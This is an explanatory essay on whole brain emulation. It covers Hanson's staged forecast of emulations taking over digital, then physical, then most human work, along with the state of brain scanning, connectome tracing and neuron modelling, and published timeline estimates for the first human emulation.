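# Whole brain emulation timelines, and the order in which digital work, robotic bodies and full displacement of labour would follow

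## What is the staged forecast, and where does it come from?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a human mind into a computer. Researchers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. A good enough model would behave like that person. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. Philosophers argue about whether such a copy would be conscious and whether it would still be the same person. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has mostly set those questions aside and has asked since 1994 what would happen to work and wages once a skilled worker could run as software that anyone with spare hardware could duplicate.

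Readers have to piece together Hanson's staged forecast from his writings. Emulations would first do jobs that need only a computer, then jobs that need a body, and eventually almost all jobs, leaving humans little paid work. Hanson states some of this outright and mentions other parts in passing, one of them in a footnote.

### How an emulation would work

In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk at the 2012 Singularity Summit, Hanson said that whole brain emulation requires a scan with enough spatial and chemical detail, a good model of every type of brain cell, and a lot of fast parallel computing.

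A functional model of a cell is a rule that takes the cell's current internal state and the signals arriving at it, and gives the signals it sends out and its next state. The scan supplies the details that differ between people, namely which cells there are, what state each is in, and which connect to which. Software then matches each scanned cell to the right rule and links the cells as they were linked in the original brain. As the computer applies the rules repeatedly, signals travel through the model much as they did through the brain.

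*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, gives a general reason from physics to expect emulation to work. Hanson pointed out that physical and chemical processes are finite and local, and that a brain's states are stable against small disturbances. A good enough model of each small unit should therefore exist, and small errors in it should not change how the whole brain behaves. He conceded that the model might be hard to find, and he required the emulation to match only the brain's general behaviour, not every detail.

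Hanson compares the procedure to porting software, that is, moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it does its job, so long as she understands the language it is in. The "language" here is the behaviour of cells and synapses. On this picture a laboratory could have a working copy of a mathematician and no theory at all of mathematical thought. Designing artificial intelligence from scratch is, in the same comparison, writing a new program, and Hanson expected that to be the harder job. (Developers today train AI systems more than they write them, and they too get results they only partly understand. But what they get is not a copy of anybody.)

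Because of this ignorance, Hanson treats an early emulation as an opaque box in the 2012 talk. Nobody can merge two of them, or take out the part that handles music and use it alone. An employer gets a whole human mind, including its expectation of having hands and eyes. Hanson thought in 1994 that an upload (his word then for an emulation) with no connection to the world would probably go mad or attempt suicide. So the forecast includes bodies, or some substitute for them, from the start.

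Emulations might also be less exact than this. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarised his point that a copy might be humanlike without being any specific human, or might do some human tasks and be alien in every other way. The staged forecast depends on exact copies because its economic effects come from copying people who are already trained, such as a lawyer who knows the law. A generic humanlike mind would have to learn the law first.

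### The steps, and the two claims inside each

In full, the forecast runs like this:

1. A first human emulation works.
2. Copies do digital work, meaning work that someone can do entirely through a computer.
3. Emulations control robotic bodies, which are general-purpose machines with senses and limbs, usually human-shaped, and take up physical jobs.
4. Emulations run purpose-built machines, each with a shape that suits one kind of task, where a human shape is a poor fit.
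5. Humans lose nearly all paid work, because emulations do it for less.

Each transition between steps in the forecast involves two separate claims, one about order and one about speed. For example, the claim that emulations will replace programmers before cleaners is about order, and emulations' lack of a body is a decent reason to believe it. The claim that cleaners will follow within two years is about speed, and it depends on how good robot hands are by then, how many bodies factories can make, what an emulation costs to run, and what the law allows. The lack of a body doesn't settle any of these questions, and the order would still be right if the gap were forty years.

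The forecast could also be wrong if good robotic bodies are already on sale when the first emulation runs. Steps 2 and 3 could then happen more or less together, making the transition fast and the order hard to see.

### What Hanson wrote

The step to digital work has the clearest source. In 1994 Hanson argued that the work uploads could do would depend on how well they could interact with the world. Even with very crude fingers and eyes or ears, he thought, they could be productive in trades that need only crude interaction, such as writing novels and doing mathematics. With more advanced android bodies or virtual reality, they might "eventually" become productive in most trades.

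That is close to "digital work first, bodies second", but Hanson is sorting trades by how good an interface they need. His novelist still has fingers, though poor ones. A reader could easily extend the example to a novelist who works through a text connection and needs no fingers, but Hanson does not do so himself. The words "or virtual reality" leave open the possibility that a convincing virtual office might be enough for most trades, without any androids. The only indication of time in the passage is the word "eventually".

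Hanson's plainest remark on order is in footnote 11, where he says janitors' jobs should be safe for longer than programmers' jobs. He gives the reason in the main text. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, which could put them at a disadvantage against ordinary workers and so limit how many they displaced at first. The footnote compares only two occupations and gives no number of years, but it is an example of the broader claim that uploads would displace digital work before physical work.

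In a 2012 talk, Hanson estimated that perhaps 80 percent of emulations would do office work at a comfortable virtual desk and perhaps 20 percent would do physical work. He had said at the start that he would describe the world after the transition, once things had settled down, so these are shares of the workforce at one moment, not successive stages. They are compatible with physical work starting on the first day or a generation later. Hanson qualified the numbers with "maybe" and gave no derivation for them.

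*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), a book about the same world, keeps this picture. Most ems (Hanson's later name for emulations) work in virtual offices, and a minority work in physical bodies. Again, the book describes an era already under way.

The step from robotic bodies to purpose-built machines has much weaker support. In the 2012 talk, Hanson expected a variety of bodies from the start, some quite alien, and argued that people would adapt, because a driver already treats a car or a bulldozer as part of her own body. Upload bodies in the 1994 essay also differ in size, reliability and energy use, and may have extra features. One worked example is a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall, whose owner thinks and moves some 260 times faster than an ordinary person. Another option is teleoperation, in which the brain stays in one place and controls a distant body over a fast connection.

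Hanson describes emulations in both androids and bulldozers, but he does not say that the androids come first. In 1994 he even allowed that machines might beat people at many specific tasks before any upload existed. Plenty of purpose-built machinery would then already exist when the first emulation arrived. Step 4, as a separate, later stage, is pieced together from different claims, and its place in the order is the reader's inference.

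Hanson does assert full displacement. In the 2012 talk, human wages fall to the cost of the competing machines, and humans can no longer live on what they earn. In *The Age of Em*, once emulations are cheap to make, they displace humans "in most jobs". But he does not present this as a fifth stage that has to wait for the fourth. Cheap copies pull pay down towards the cost of running a copy, and this can happen in one trade at a time, as in his 1994 example of contract law.

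Hanson writes a good deal about how fast the economy as a whole would change, but almost nothing about the gaps between stages. In his 1994 essay, he predicts a "sharp transition" that starts when investors see money in uploads. He also lists things that would slow the change. Labour markets take time to absorb new workers. People learn most jobs by watching colleagues, who would at first be human. The physical processes that uploads managed would run at human pace, so very fast minds might not be worth the extra hardware. He adds that a later transition might be more sudden, because the supporting technologies would have had longer to mature.

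The later estimates are of much faster growth. In the talk the economy could double every month or week, and in the book every few weeks. These doubling times do not imply that the stages would also be weeks apart. One basis for the book's estimate is the time that factories today need to duplicate their own mass, and those factories rely on human manual labour. The estimate may be a fair guide to growth after emulations have bodies, or while humans still do the manual work, but it cannot be used to predict how long the wait for bodies would be. The only date Hanson gives for any of this in the book is that cheap emulations may come "within perhaps a century". The essay and the talk have no schedule for the stages.

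### A search for an explicit version

If Hanson did not write the full sequence down in one place, one of his readers might have. The 2014 reading group spent a week on emulation, and Grace asked how expensive the first emulations would be and how soon they would be cheap enough to replace an average worker. Nobody in the thread's 139 comments states the full sequence or gives a date in reply to her.

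The closest thing to a staged forecast is a scenario in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, where a commenter named Paul Crowley answered a question about whom a company would emulate first. He assumed that emulation arrived very soon, that it needed vast amounts of hardware, and that emulations ran no faster than people. In his scenario, the first subjects are dying volunteers. Then come the very rich, who buy emulation to escape terminal illness, and at some point a healthy rich person arranges their own death in order to be scanned, amid a great deal of publicity. Emulation for work comes only later, as researchers studying emulated brains find shortcuts that make emulations faster, even on the same hardware. When emulations are cheap enough to copy, companies lend top lawyers and programmers the money to pay for their scans.

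Crowley's scenario stops about there, at the edge of what he calls a "Hansonesque" world, and includes no robots. He warned that it combines so many assumptions that it covers only a small part of what could happen. The scenario supports step 2, since the first two workers copied are desk workers. It also adds a stage before step 2 that Hanson's version lacks, in which emulation is a luxury medical service and has no effect on the labour market.

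Another exchange in the thread bears on steps 3 and 4 and challenges the usual order. A commenter named SteveG argued that employers would not want faithful copies for long. To control a piece of equipment, he wrote, it makes more sense to connect it to the simulated mind than to simulate nerves running to imaginary fingers. He also expected employers to want better memory, no sleep and no wandering attention, and concluded that an economy of humanlike emulations could be at most an interim phase. Grace doubted much of this. She did not see how anyone, given only an emulation, would make a worker who never lost focus. But she guessed that he was right about the equipment, because attaching an emulated mind to a machine is probably easier than building a robot body to operate the machine.

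If so, purpose-built machines would come before human-shaped bodies, at least where the machine already exists and has electronic controls. This is weak evidence, since it is one guess in a comment thread, but the opposite order has no better support in Hanson's own texts.

### The condition underneath

The forecast assumes that emulation arrives before any other kind of AI that can do most human work. This condition is in the title of the 1994 essay. Hanson based it on the belief that intelligence is among the hardest things to design. He called this an impression from nine years of AI research and noted that many researchers disagreed. In *The Age of Em* he still expected other AI to be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations came. Without the condition, step 2 would be doubtful, because there would be little demand for a copied lawyer if ordinary software already did the legal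 work for less.

In the reading group, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that copying a brain blindly and learning from it are two ends of a continuum. On the way to a cheap emulation, researchers would pick up principles useful for other AI, and machines might pass humans in various fields before any emulation was cheap enough to replace people broadly. He thought that emulation, if it came first, was unusually likely to bring a sudden jump in capability, but that much the same reasoning made it somewhat unlikely to come first. On this view, the conditions that favour a fast version of the forecast (poor understanding of the brain, excellent scanning, plentiful computing) are also those in which it is most likely to happen at all.

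### A plan that put bodies first

The 2045 Initiative, which the Russian entrepreneur Dmitry Itskov founded in 2011 to extend human life, published a plan with a different order, in which robotic bodies came first. Between 2015 and 2020, a living person would control a humanlike robot remotely through a brain-computer interface. Between 2020 and 2025, surgeons would move a dying person's brain into such a body. An artificial brain to which someone's personality could be transferred, roughly an emulation, would follow only between 2030 and 2035, and a hologram-like body between 2040 and 2045.

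The periods for the first two goals have passed. Paralysed volunteers in research trials have moved robotic arms using implanted electrodes, which achieves part of the 2020 goal but is far short of a substitute body. No surgeon has put a living human brain into a machine. The periods for the artificial brain and the hologram are still ahead, but both were meant to build on earlier work that was not finished on time.

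Itskov's order differs from Hanson's largely because Itskov was planning for dying people, who want a body, while Hanson was considering employers, who don't need an emulated contract lawyer to have one. The first goal of Itskov's plan was a robot controlled by a living person, which did not require an emulation. Robotic bodies can therefore develop independently of emulation, and step 3 comes after step 2 only if they are still inadequate or too expensive when the first emulations are ready to work.

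## What has to work before a human brain can be emulated, and how far has each part come?

The forecast's first step, a working human emulation, requires a long chain of laboratory work. Researchers have to preserve a dead brain, slice or swell it, and image it finely enough to show synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to the next. Software has to follow each neuron through the images, and somebody has to find the software's mistakes. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their synapses. Researchers still have to model how each neuron and synapse functions, then test the assembled emulation against recordings from living brains.

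*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work for a worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. It requires an emulation to reproduce the internal causes of a brain's behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. A language model trained on someone's diary might write very much like her, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain should have the memory, or report that it has none, because its answers have the same internal causes as hers.

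Nobody has fully emulated the brain of any animal, even a worm with 300 neurons, but some of the necessary parts are much further along than others.

### Slicing, swelling and imaging

The scan destroys the brain. After death, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, remove the brain and, in the standard method, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The preserved tissue lasts long enough for imaging to take years if necessary.

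A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres wide, and the gap between its two cells is 20 to 30 nanometres. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide. Specialists therefore want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) of 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres. Electron microscopes have had fine enough resolution since the 1930s, and nearly all synapse-level connectomes so far have come from them.

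Electron microscopes show the shape of neurons very well but their chemistry very poorly. The images give some hint of whether a neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours, but they do not show which receptors are at a synapse or which ion channels (pores that let charge in and out) are in the neuron's membrane. These molecules help determine how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires.

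Expansion microscopy overcomes the light microscope's resolution limit by enlarging the tissue. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer much like the absorbent filling of a nappy, then add water to make it swell. A 2025 method called LICONN expanded mouse cortex roughly 16-fold and resolved about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, enough to trace every neuron in the sample. Antibodies can then mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue, and another group showed more than 20 of them in one mouse specimen by staining it repeatedly. But swelling can distort tissue, and the LICONN sample was about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Nobody has tried the technique on anything close to the size of a human brain.

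X-ray imaging is a third option. It has resolved single synapses in specialised laboratory conditions, but the one large project that aims to image a whole human brain with X-rays works at a resolution of 300 nanometres, which is too coarse to trace the brain's wiring.

*Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that 20 electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in about five years, or 100 machine-years, for $200–300 million. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so imaging one would take 240,000 machine-years if scanning gets no faster. Zanichelli and colleagues quote a figure of 30,000 microscopes running for a decade, or 300,000 machine-years. The two figures are close, as expected, because both start from present scanning speeds.

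The same calculation for expansion microscopy starts from the LICONN sample, which took 6.5 hours to image. At that rate, one microscope would image about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year, which is slower than an electron microscope. But LICONN used ordinary optics, and faster light microscopes exist. ExA-SPIM collects 946 million voxels a second, compared with LICONN's 17 million, though its resolution is 250 nanometres at best. The last row of the table is for a hypothetical microscope that combines LICONN's resolution with ExA-SPIM's speed.

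| Method | Mouse brain, machine-years | Human brain, machine-years |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy at present speeds | about 100 | 240,000–300,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | about 370 | about 890,000 |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's resolution and ExA-SPIM's speed (not yet built) | about 7 | about 16,000 |

An ExA-SPIM microscope costs $175,000 to $250,000. Scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 of them in the hypothetical case, for a total of $3–4 billion. That excludes chemicals, staff, buildings and storage. It also assumes the tissue is imaged only once, but each further round of staining requires imaging it again.

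Schons guesses that a complete connectome, including tracing, would cost the low hundreds of millions of dollars for the first mouse and about $100 billion for the first human, with later human brains costing tens of billions each. He multiplies the mouse figure by 1,000 to get the human one, which is close to the ratio of neurons. But imaging time depends on volume, and the volume ratio is more than twice as large. Scaling up Wellcome's imaging estimate by volume gives $480–720 billion for imaging alone, so his $100 billion total is possible only if microscopy becomes cheaper.

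The images also have to be stored. At 10-nanometre resolution and two bytes per voxel, images of a whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over two thousand times as much. Compression has shrunk electron microscope data by up to 128 times while keeping the images good enough to trace neurons.

### Tracing the wiring and checking it

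Tracing software has to determine which voxels belong to which neuron. It can wrongly split one neuron into pieces or join two neurons into one, so a human proofreader then scrolls through the images and corrects the errors. A fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to check, according to Schons, while a mouse neuron, with its far bushier branches, can take 40 hours or more.

Proofreading used to make mapping a whole mammal brain look hopeless. In the Wellcome estimate, proofreading one mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, dozens of times the cost of imaging it, and the whole project could take 17 years.

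In 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a tracing system with a neural network trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When the system proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how closely the result matches a real neuron's branching and proportions, and the system rejects poor matches. Schons estimates that this cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. That would reduce the Wellcome figure to $90–260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise judge that the newest methods bring proofreading and imaging costs level.

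The starting figure is uncertain, however. Schons also puts the current cost of proofreading in rodents at about $1,000 per neuron. At that rate, 70 million mouse neurons would cost $70 billion, or nearly $1 billion after the 80-fold reduction. That reduction is a projection, since nobody has traced a whole mouse brain.

E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, makes neurons easier to tell apart before software traces them. It uses viruses to make each neuron produce a random combination of 18 proteins, then stains the proteins to give each cell a colour code. Software can then match two pieces of one neuron across a gap by their shared code. In a mouse sample of about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, this raised tracing accuracy eightfold over single-colour staining. The method requires delivering genes to the brain while the animal is alive, which would be a major demand on a human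 volunteer.

An 80-fold cut in proofreading time is still far too small for a human brain. Experts who corrected neurons in a piece of human cortex spent more than 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, and an 80-fold cut would still leave close to 4 billion, or nearly two million working years. Even this is probably too low, because the piece was a slab 170 micrometres thick, with many branches cut off at its faces. Proofreading a human connectome therefore has to be almost fully automated. Schons thinks this is coming soon and reports that many in the field agree. He calculates that for a human connectome to cost $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent. In small animals it is now about $100, down from $16,500 for the first worm.

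### Giving each neuron its rule

Suppose the map is finished and correct. It is still a drawing. To make it run, modellers give each neuron an equation, and the simplest one in wide use is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" rule:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R · I

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ its resting value, I the current arriving through synapses, R the membrane's resistance, and τ the time the voltage takes to decay. Input raises V, and current leaking through the membrane brings it back toward V₀. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, its voltage resets, and every neuron downstream receives a pulse whose size depends on the strength of the synapse between them. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and follow the ion channels in each. Schons writes that even a modest digital neuron has hundreds of adjustable numbers, and a detailed one can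 have millions.

The connectome supplies some of the numbers a model needs. It shows which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, but not how strong each synapse is in a working brain or how fast each neuron recovers. Researchers usually estimate the missing numbers by recording living neurons and adjusting the model until its activity matches. But quite different settings can produce the same activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the settings are right. Intervening in the neurons' activity helps a great deal. With optogenetics, researchers add light-sensitive proteins to chosen neurons, switch those neurons on or off with light, and see which others respond.

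In 2023, Randi and colleagues measured how signals travel between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. This is one of the field's more awkward results for anyone hoping to predict behaviour from a connectome, although worms may rely on such signals more than mammals do.

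Recording neural activity gets harder as brains get bigger. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell detail. The largest mouse recording covers about a million neurons across the top of the cortex, read twice a second. Light scatters in tissue, so microscopes can't follow single cells much more than a millimetre down. Reading every human neuron 200 times a second would require about nine million times the data rate of that mouse recording. Zanichelli and colleagues regard that as permanently out of reach.

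The plan is to work out the link between structure and function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and use it to predict how human neurons behave from their shape, wiring and molecules. Based on the evidence, I think whether this can work is the largest open question in brain emulation apart from learning.

Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The right microscope depends on what data the predictions need. If they need only shapes, electron microscopy is enough. If they also need a handful of proteins, expansion microscopy can show them. If they need hundreds, as Schons thinks possible, the scan costs above are far too low.

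Schons expects the first emulations to be generic brains, because the rules would come from many animals and donors. The staged forecast, however, requires copies of particular people with their memories.

A human emulation would also be hard to test. Researchers can check a model of a fly's brain against recordings that were not used to build it, or see whether it predicts what happens when a neuron is silenced. Such data hardly exist for the human brain, so a human emulation would have to be tested mostly on its behaviour. Neuroscientists object that an emulation can behave correctly for the wrong reasons. That might not matter to an employer, but behaviour can be tested only after the scan has destroyed the brain.

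### A model that cannot learn

Brains learn largely by changing their synapses, which neuroscientists call plasticity. A model can leave out plasticity by holding every synapse at the strength it had when the person died.

Such a frozen model might seem normal at first because it would keep what the person had learned, so far as that was stored in the synapses, but it could not form lasting new memories. Activity circulating in the fixed network could sustain a train of thought for seconds or perhaps minutes, much as people hold a phone number in mind. A frozen lawyer could answer a question about contract law, but by the afternoon she would have forgotten the client's name, the facts of the case and her supervisor's corrections. She also could not learn a new job by watching colleagues. An employer could perhaps restart her for each short task, but the market for that is much smaller than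 the one in the forecast.

Definitions differ on whether an emulation must include plasticity. The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* lists nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, varied cell types and realistic timing among its minimum requirements, but does not mention plasticity. Schons includes plasticity among the requirements for any viable emulation, and says no existing model meets them all. A laboratory could therefore meet the looser definition and correctly announce a human emulation that was unable to do a job.

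To include plasticity, an emulation must model how each kind of synapse changes, and learning this requires observing the same synapse before and after a change. Electron and expansion microscopy capture only a single moment, in dead tissue. Microscopes that work in living animals reach only the upper layers of a mammal's brain, and their large recordings show which neurons are active, not how strong their synapses are. Researchers can measure synapses directly with electrodes in slices of living tissue, but only a few cells at a time and away from the rest of the brain.

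Hormones and neuropeptides (small signalling proteins) also affect how brains change over hours and days, which makes those changes harder to model. Chemists have identified 500 to 850 peptides in the mouse brain, but working sensors exist for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides altogether. Modellers have rules of thumb for how synapses change. A common one strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. No one knows whether running such rules for a month in an emulated whole brain would produce a person who had learned something or one whose mind no longer worked coherently. If the rules turn out to be much the same in everyone, researchers would need to find them only once.

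### Worm, fly and fish

The connectome of the worm *C. elegans* has been available since 1986, and sceptics often cite the lack of a convincing worm emulation as an argument against brain emulation. The lack is partly explained by how hard it is to record the worm's neurons while it bends and thrashes. The best recordings capture about half of them. Worms of the same age also differ in as many as 40 to 50 percent of their synaptic connections.

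BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, is the most complete attempt so far. It models 136 of the worm's 300 neurons in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles in simulated fluid. Sensory input from the body feeds back to the neurons. The team checked five representative neurons against electrode recordings and set the properties of the others by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's pattern of correlations resembled that of real worms. The model worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does, and removing its synapses or the neurons' branches impairs its movement. This movement is stronger evidence for the model than the resemblance in neural activity, which the team tuned the synapses to produce, but it is only one behaviour.

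Fruit fly research has given stronger evidence that wiring matters. Shiu and colleagues (2024) took the connectome of an adult fly, with more than 127,000 checked neurons and some 50 million synapses, and gave every neuron the same integrate-and-fire rule. They calculated the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one number for the whole brain, with a plus or minus sign based on the neuron's predicted transmitter. They fitted only that one number, choosing it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 pulses a second drove a feeding muscle's neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum. The model's 164 predictions included which neurons would respond and how silencing particular cells in live flies would affect feeding or grooming, and 91 percent of them were correct.

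For a model with one free number this is remarkable. But it covers two well-studied circuits, its neurons are silent until stimulated, and it leaves out most chemical modulation as well as gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. It has no body either. (Shiu is also one of the five authors of the 2025 review, and declares equity in a company called Eon Systems, so the review's praise isn't quite disinterested.)

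Other groups have built simulated fly bodies. NeuroMechFly has 65 body segments and can follow a scent around obstacles, and a model by Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) walks and flies along the paths of real flies. The second model is controlled by an artificial neural network trained to copy those movements. Convincing footage of a simulated fly is therefore poor evidence of an emulated brain, unless the connectome model itself produces the movement and removing specific neurons disrupts it as it would in a real fly.

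Larval zebrafish are transparent, which makes them the best animals for recording neural activity. One collaboration recorded over 70,000 of a single fish's roughly 100,000 neurons for two hours while the fish responded to moving patterns, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope to map its wiring. Modellers most want recordings and wiring from the same individual. Schons wrote that the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The recording took about one reading a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons.

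### Mouse and human

The main achievement in the mouse is the MICrONS consortium's 2025 reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. The team recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons in an awake mouse over 14 sessions of 80 minutes each, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Software found about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 people had corrected just over 1,700 axons by hand, so most of the reconstruction was still unchecked.

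The best predictions of brain activity in mice don't use the brain's wiring. Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching films. After learning from eight mice, the network could adapt to a new mouse and predict the activity of its neurons better than a network trained on that mouse alone. By the test of the diary, this is very good imitation, and it covers only vision.

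The largest human sample imaged at synaptic resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of a brain. Surgeons removed it during an operation for epilepsy. Software picked out about 16,000 cells in it, and the first release included 104 that people had proofread. Recordings of neural activity are also sparse. During brain surgery, a modern probe can follow up to about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes.

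Researchers at Fudan University in China have simulated 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, but their model lacks most of what an emulation would need. They estimated its wiring from scans of a living brain in blocks three millimetres wide, each holding a vast number of neurons. The model has far fewer synapses than a real brain and contains no person's memories. Its activity correlated at 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex, after the team had tuned it on scans of the same kind. The project showed that a supercomputer can simulate that many neurons, though at well below natural speed.

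### People, money and data

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably fewer than 5,000 counting neighbouring fields. The short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades, most of it in small academic grants. Public money is also unreliable. A $33 million Harvard-led project to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain seems to have lost support when American funding priorities changed in early 2025, though the work appears to have continued.

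According to the summary, experimental data is the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Work on the worm supports this, since a model of its 300 neurons fits easily on an ordinary computer, but nobody can yet set the parameters properly. Simeon and colleagues (2024) used recordings of 284 worms to predict neural activity about 20 time steps ahead. If more data kept reducing the error at the rate they observed, predicting 180 steps would take recordings of roughly 8,400 worms.

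Some useful data already exist, but laboratories have not made them public. Experts privately told Zanichelli and colleagues that they assume less than 5 percent of all neural recordings are public. Collecting new data at the scale of a fly or a small fish would cost more than releasing existing data. A full attempt at emulating a brain of under a million neurons would need something in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Besides producing a model, the attempt would show how much each kind of measurement improves one, which nobody planning a mouse or human scan can now work out.

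## When could the first human emulation run?

Published dates for the first human emulation range from the late 2040s to about 2125. Forecasters disagree about the science and mean different things by "emulation". Some would count a generic human brain running on a computer, while others require a copy of one particular person.

### The 2008 roadmap

The oldest detailed attempt to answer this question, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), came from a 2007 workshop in Oxford. It lists eleven levels of detail for a brain model, from treating whole regions as single units down to the quantum behaviour of molecules, with finer levels needing far more computing power.

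Nobody yet knows which level would be enough. The answer depends on whether brains have what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level below which modellers can ignore the details. Computers have it, because their logic doesn't depend on the exact currents in their wires, so an engineer can copy the logic and ignore the currents. If brains don't, emulation may be impossible in practice. In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6, though two thought a cruder model might be enough and two wanted detail about proteins, at least to begin with.

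| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year a $1 million machine suffices, ordinary-computer trend | Same, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of neurons, state of synapses | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages along each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
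| 8 | Also proteins and the states of their complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |

The level 5 estimate comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ short compartments, each needing 1,000 operations per step at 10,000 steps a second, for a total of 10²² operations a second. The dates come from extending trends in computing per dollar, which had been growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. A project with $1 billion can buy a thousand times as much computing as one with $1 million, so its dates are 19 years earlier on the ordinary computer trend and 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend.

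Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if level 5 is enough. On the slower trend, only the billion-dollar project would achieve this, just before mid-century in 2049 (2068 minus 19).

The faster trend has already failed. It implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁹ operations per second by about 2023. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about that speed, which would take 20,000 of today's GPUs, the chips that also run AI. At tens of thousands of dollars each, the GPUs would cost several hundred million dollars, and they would still spend most of their time moving data. The slower trend has held up much better.

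These dates are for computing only. Sandberg and Bostrom described what scanning and neuroscience had to achieve but gave no dates for it.

### Why the last part to arrive sets the date

Suppose that scanning, modelling and computing each have an independent 50 percent chance of being ready by 2060. The chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. For the combined chance to reach 50 percent, each would need a chance of about 79 percent. If the rules for learning turn out to be a fourth problem with the same odds, the combined chance drops to about 6 percent. Asking an expert in each field for a likely date and taking the latest answer will therefore usually give a date that is too early.

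The parts are probably not independent, though. Better scans help neuroscientists, and one rich funder could pay for everything. Say there is an even chance that somebody funds a large emulation programme. With the programme each part has an 80 percent chance of being ready by 2060, and without it 20 percent. Taken singly, each part still has a 50 percent chance, but the chance of all three is now

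0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.256 + 0.004 = 26 percent,

about double the earlier figure. If the programme affects only scanning and modelling, and computing goes its own way, the result is 17 percent. The most that correlation can do is make the three succeed or fail together, and then the chance is 50 percent. It can't go higher, because all three cannot be ready more often than any one of them is.

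### Sandberg's 100,000 futures

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, worked through the same problem by simulation. For each of 100,000 imaginary futures, his program drew the following at random:

- the level of detail an emulation needs, centred on the electrophysiology side of the 2008 scale, which fixes the computing requirement C
- the project's computing budget B, between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely
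- a curve M(t) for computing per dollar, which follows past data and eventually levels off
- a year within the next 30 in which serious work on brain-scale scanning begins
- the time from that start to a working scan, typically about ten years
- the time from the same start until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model, with a much wider spread (a standard deviation of 30 years)

Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C. The emulation date is then

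T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

Scanning and neuroscience share a start date, so they are correlated, while hardware is independent of both.

The median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 percent before 2040. These figures cover only the futures in which an emulation arrives. In the other 20 percent, it never does because computing levels off too soon. Counting those as well, half of all the futures have an emulation by around 2070. Sandberg warned against taking the 20 percent seriously as a probability.

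An earlier version of the paper, with different data on computing, had a median of 2059. Hanson criticised that version in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, mainly because Sandberg had forced the cost of computing to approach a fixed floor by about 2040. Sandberg's later version includes a run with no floor, in which computing grows exponentially for ever. Removing the floor made the median later, at 2115, although one would expect it to bring emulation closer. This happens because a plain exponential follows the slow long-run average and misses the speed-up after 2000, which the levelling curve picks up. Two defensible ways of fitting the same data therefore give medians half a century apart.

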